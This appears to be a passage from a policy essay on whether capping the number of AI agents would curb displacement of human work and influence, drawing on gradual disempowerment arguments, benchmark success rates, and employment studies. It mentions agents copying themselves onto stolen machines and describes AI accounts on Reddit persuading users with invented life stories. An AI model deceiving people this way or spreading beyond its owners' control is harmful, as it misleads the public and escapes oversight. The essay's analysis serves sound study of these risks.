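| The bakery's ordering agent | A mill and a bank | Yes, on what it spends |
| The travel company's 801 sessions | A model developer, airlines, payment companies | Mostly, since the developer can count sessions |
| A telephone scammer's agents | A telephone company, and a bank to receive the money | Partly, if both companies check |
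| The resident's letter writers | The town's website | Only if the town asks for credentials |
| A foreign translation firm's agents | Customers, by email | No |
| Agents that copy themselves onto stolen machines | Nobody | No |

Some evidence suggests that pressure on gatekeepers works. The 2014 study of Google accounts found that the price of a verified account dropped by 30–40% while sellers relied on free internet phone numbers. The price recovered after Google penalized registrations through the phone providers that sellers abused most. Maleki and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish why prices changed.

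But limits of this kind most affect owners who do business openly, who are already the easiest to sue. Engineers ran into the same problem when they proposed requiring senders' computers to do some work for every email. Maleki and colleagues cite a study which concluded that this wouldn't stop spam, because spammers could use hijacked computers, and requiring enough work to deter them would also burden ordinary senders. Spammers and scammers who want to make money must eventually collect it, usually through a company that can check who they are, but people who only want to flood a comment page never face that check.

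## Whether the number of agents tracks the displacement of people

Even if every owner complied, a cap on the number of agents would protect people from displacement only if having fewer agents meant that people lost less of their work, income and influence to AI. In the best-known account of how people could lose these things, the number of agents is only a minor factor.

### How people could lose influence gradually

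In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. People can buy coffee because somebody pays them for their work. Pay for labor has been around 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work more cheaply, the money would go to the AI's owners, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers want.

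A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials can refuse an order, and soldiers can refuse to defend an unpopular ruler. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The same would be true of a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies and used machines as police.

Cultures have also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep spreading it.

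AI can displace people without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues list cheap copying as one of several pressures on employers, along with competition and the lack of minimum wages and payroll taxes for AI. Expectations can also displace people before any agent does the work. If students expect AI to take over translation, they stop studying it and the trade shrinks.

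People might live comfortably on benefits or shares but have little say, while AI systems direct most of the economy. In the worse case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

### Whether people could stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lost jobs to earlier machines found others because those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move on to harder ones. They think AI may compete with people at nearly every mental task. In their simple model, wages rise while AI takes over some of the tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages today are therefore compatible with the theory, which makes it hard to test early.

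Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow them down. In them, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be unusual. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the worst upheavals may come from the anticipation of advanced AI. The bills to ban superintelligence and stop new data centers look like early examples of this reaction.

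Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying and persuasion, a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and police with good enough AI could prevent protests. Jedlička is probably right that people would fight back, but much depends on whether they do so while employers and governments still need them.

Arbel and colleagues face the same worry, since their AI-run companies could come to own much of the economy. They reply that a government could tax those companies and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. People would also keep the vote, which they could use to ban AI from critical sectors or to make developers train models in different ways so that AIs don't all end up with the same goals.

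Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who live on government payments have less power over the government than citizens whose taxes fund it. Norway is an apparent counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and the money hasn't led its governments to ignore voters. But Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The main disagreement is over whether votes would still constrain a government that needs nothing else from its voters, which no country has tested.

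### How much work a number of agents does

In all these arguments, people lose influence because AI does more of the work, whether one system does it or ten thousand agents do. The amount of useful work that a team of agents does in a day is roughly

W = N × h × s × q

where N is the number of agents, h is the hours each one works, s is how many tasks it attempts per hour, and q is the share of its results that are good enough to use. A cap limits only N.

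The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, measures something close to q for paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as design, video and data analysis. AI agents get the same instructions and files, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the original test succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

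The table uses those success rates with invented speeds.

| Team | Agents | Hours a day | Projects each agent tries per hour | Share good enough | Good projects a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow agents | 300 | 20 | 0.05 | 21% | 63 |
| A few fast agents on a better model | 10 | 20 | 1 | 41.3% | 83 |
| The 300 slow agents on the better model | 300 | 20 | 0.05 | 41.3% | 124 |

Ten agents do more work than 300 in this example because they are twenty times as fast and succeed about twice as often. A twentyfold difference in speed is large but possible. Some specialized chips generate more than 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, while ordinary services often generate around 50. An agent's overall speedup is smaller because it also has to wait for web pages to load and programs to run.

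Changing the model nearly doubles the output of the same 300 agents. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, they would have finished between seven and eight good projects a day. To keep output at that level with a cap, a government would have had to cut the 300 agents to 18 within 13 months.

The index doesn't measure what share of freelancers AI could replace. Its projects are self-contained, whereas a freelancer also finds clients, works out what they want and makes changes afterward. Someone also has to notice when the agent fails. Suppose every client tried an agent first and hired a person only when the agent failed. At a 41% success rate, freelancers would get 59 of every 100 projects, whether one agent did all 100 in turn or a hundred agents did one each, though clients would wait much longer for the single agent.

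People who want a cap can answer that the number of agents, N, is the factor that grows most easily. If all owners use similar models at similar speeds, the amount of work is proportional to the number of agents, so counting them is a fair way to measure it. Copying also lets AI take over a whole trade at once. If an agent were exactly as good and as fast as one translator and nobody could copy it, it would take one translator's job. A low cap could therefore slow displacement if lawmakers kept lowering it as agents improved, but it would lose much of its effect if they never changed it.

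More AI work doesn't always mean less work for people, either. Suppose 100 translators each translate ten pages a day. Agents then start writing the first drafts, at 100 pages a day each, and a translator who only corrects drafts can finish 50 pages a day. Translation gets cheaper, so customers order more of it.

| Pages ordered per day | Agents needed | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no more than before) | 10 | 20 |
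| 3,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |

The trade with the most agents also employs the most people. If agents no longer needed people to correct them, the last column would fall to zero in every row, regardless of the number of agents.

### What the employment data measure

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed American evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

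Overall employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed to AI of five groups of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

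Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to the AI. It was flat or rising where people mostly use the AI to help with their own work, as the translators do when they correct drafts.

They don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and some of the differences began before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than ADP's records, which include few very small firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed, although they were responding to an earlier version of the study.

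Remote work is a rival explanation, because many of the jobs that AI can help with are ones people can also do from home. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. When they separated the two effects, remote work's effect on junior hiring persisted and AI's largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap remains after accounting for remote work. The disagreement is unresolved, but Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and the gap in the ADP records kept widening into 2026.

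French evidence looks somewhat similar to American evidence. A Banque de France paper from October 2026 found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Genre and Parpais, also writing for the Banque de France, report that in a survey of about 7,000 firms early that year, two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons.

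Canada shows less sign of an effect. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Growth was weaker for younger and less educated employees, but they couldn't separate the effect of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. CityNews (2026) reports that a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

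None of these researchers counted agents. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, researchers usually match employment records with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, or of how much people in it use AI. This method would not distinguish a bank with ten agents from one with ten thousand if both employed the same kinds of workers.

To find out whether the number of agents matters, researchers would have to match payroll records with the number of agent sessions each company runs. Cloud companies have the session counts and payroll companies have the employment records, but combining them would not solve a problem that Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise about comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. A growing company may hire more people and start more agents at the same time, which would make agents seem to create jobs. A translation company that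 runs no agents might also lay off translators after losing customers to a firm that does. Nobody has yet shown whether displacement rises with the number of agents.

### Where the number does matter

The number of agents matters most directly when someone hands things out per head. Suppose a town holds a lottery for 100 summer campsites, and 1,000 residents enter once each. If one of them also has 1,000 agents enter under invented names, he holds about half the entries and can expect about 50 campsites. His agents don't need to be fast or clever, because each entry counts the same, so N is almost the only factor in the formula that matters here.

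Ticket sellers already have this problem with ordinary software. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission sued a ticket reseller, Key Investment Group, for getting around Ticketmaster's purchase limits. According to the complaint, the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per customer. The commission relied on the BOTS Act of 2016, which forbids evading such limits but doesn't restrict how many programs anyone may run.

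Public consultations are vulnerable because officials often treat the number of comments as a sign of public feeling. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy campaigns. When the agency's staff contacted a few of the named senders, some said they hadn't written. The board could not tell how many residents really objected, though this doesn't prove that the campaign changed the result or that most of the senders were invented.

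An agency can partly protect itself by weighing arguments instead of counting letters, but it still has to read the letters. At two minutes each, the thousand letters that one resident's agents sent to his town would take an official 33 hours to read. The town could have an AI summarize them, but officials would then depend on AI to learn what residents think, which is the kind of dependence Kulveit and colleagues fear.

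The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, chose a simpler protection. Some scientists had begun submitting large numbers of grant applications, apparently with the help of AI, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. Since September 2025, each scientist can submit at most six a year, however many agents they use to write them. The rule protects reviewers' time without requiring a definition of an agent, and it works because the agency knows who each applicant is.

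In online debate, a few good accounts may persuade more people than many poor ones. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and mark the comments that succeed. A few dozen accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned over a hundred of these marks. In the researchers' draft results, the AI's comments persuaded people at least three times as often as ordinary users' comments did. Some accounts used invented life stories, including one of a trauma counselor. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish it. A limit on accounts per person would have made the experiment harder to run but wouldn't have made the individual comments less persuasive.

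Numbers also matter in Crawley and Tanaka's model, but it is about runaway growth and not job loss.

### Other things a limit could count

A government that wants to limit displacement could measure it more directly than by counting agents. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of economic output that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely read or watched material that comes mainly from AI. The table compares three possible measures with the number of agents in four cases.

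| Case | Agents | Computing power | Jobs and pay lost | Decisions AI makes about other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's team on the Navier–Stokes problem | 10,000 | Very high | Almost none | None |
| One system that answers all of a large company's calls | Possibly one | Moderate | A whole department's | Many, such as refunds |
| The firm that took the translator's clients | Depends on the firm | Low | Hers | Few |
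| The resident who sent his town a thousand letters | Up to 1,000 | Almost none | None | None |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, and it gives a rough idea of how much work AI does. But by that measure, the Navier–Stokes team would rank first.

A limit based on income would track the harm more closely, but it is hard to decide which income AI has earned. If a translator charges $200 for a day of correcting AI drafts, a statistician would have to choose how much of the $200 to credit to the AI. The total earned by all workers is easier to measure. A legislature could, for example, raise taxes on AI companies whenever labor's share of the economy fell below 55%, much as Casar's token tax would rise with unemployment. But that share changes slowly, and it would stay high if a few people earned enormous salaries while many others lost their jobs.

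Job counts can hide the same kind of change. In the ADP records, total employment rose while employment of young people in exposed occupations fell, so a rule based on total employment would not have reacted. A rule based on the hiring of people under 26 would have reacted sooner, but it might also have reacted to remote work or high interest rates, and AI companies would then have had good reason to complain.

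The share of decisions is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, since people could keep their jobs and pay and still lose control. It is also easy to fake. Suppose a law requires a person to decide on every loan, and a bank has one officer approve 600 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. On paper a person made every decision, but the officer had only 48 seconds for each. An inspector could test this by slipping in plainly wrong recommendations and counting how many the officer catches, as inspectors test airport security by trying to carry fake weapons through.

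Kulveit and colleagues expect any limit on AI's influence to be a stopgap. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt one, the others may grow richer, and the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least say.
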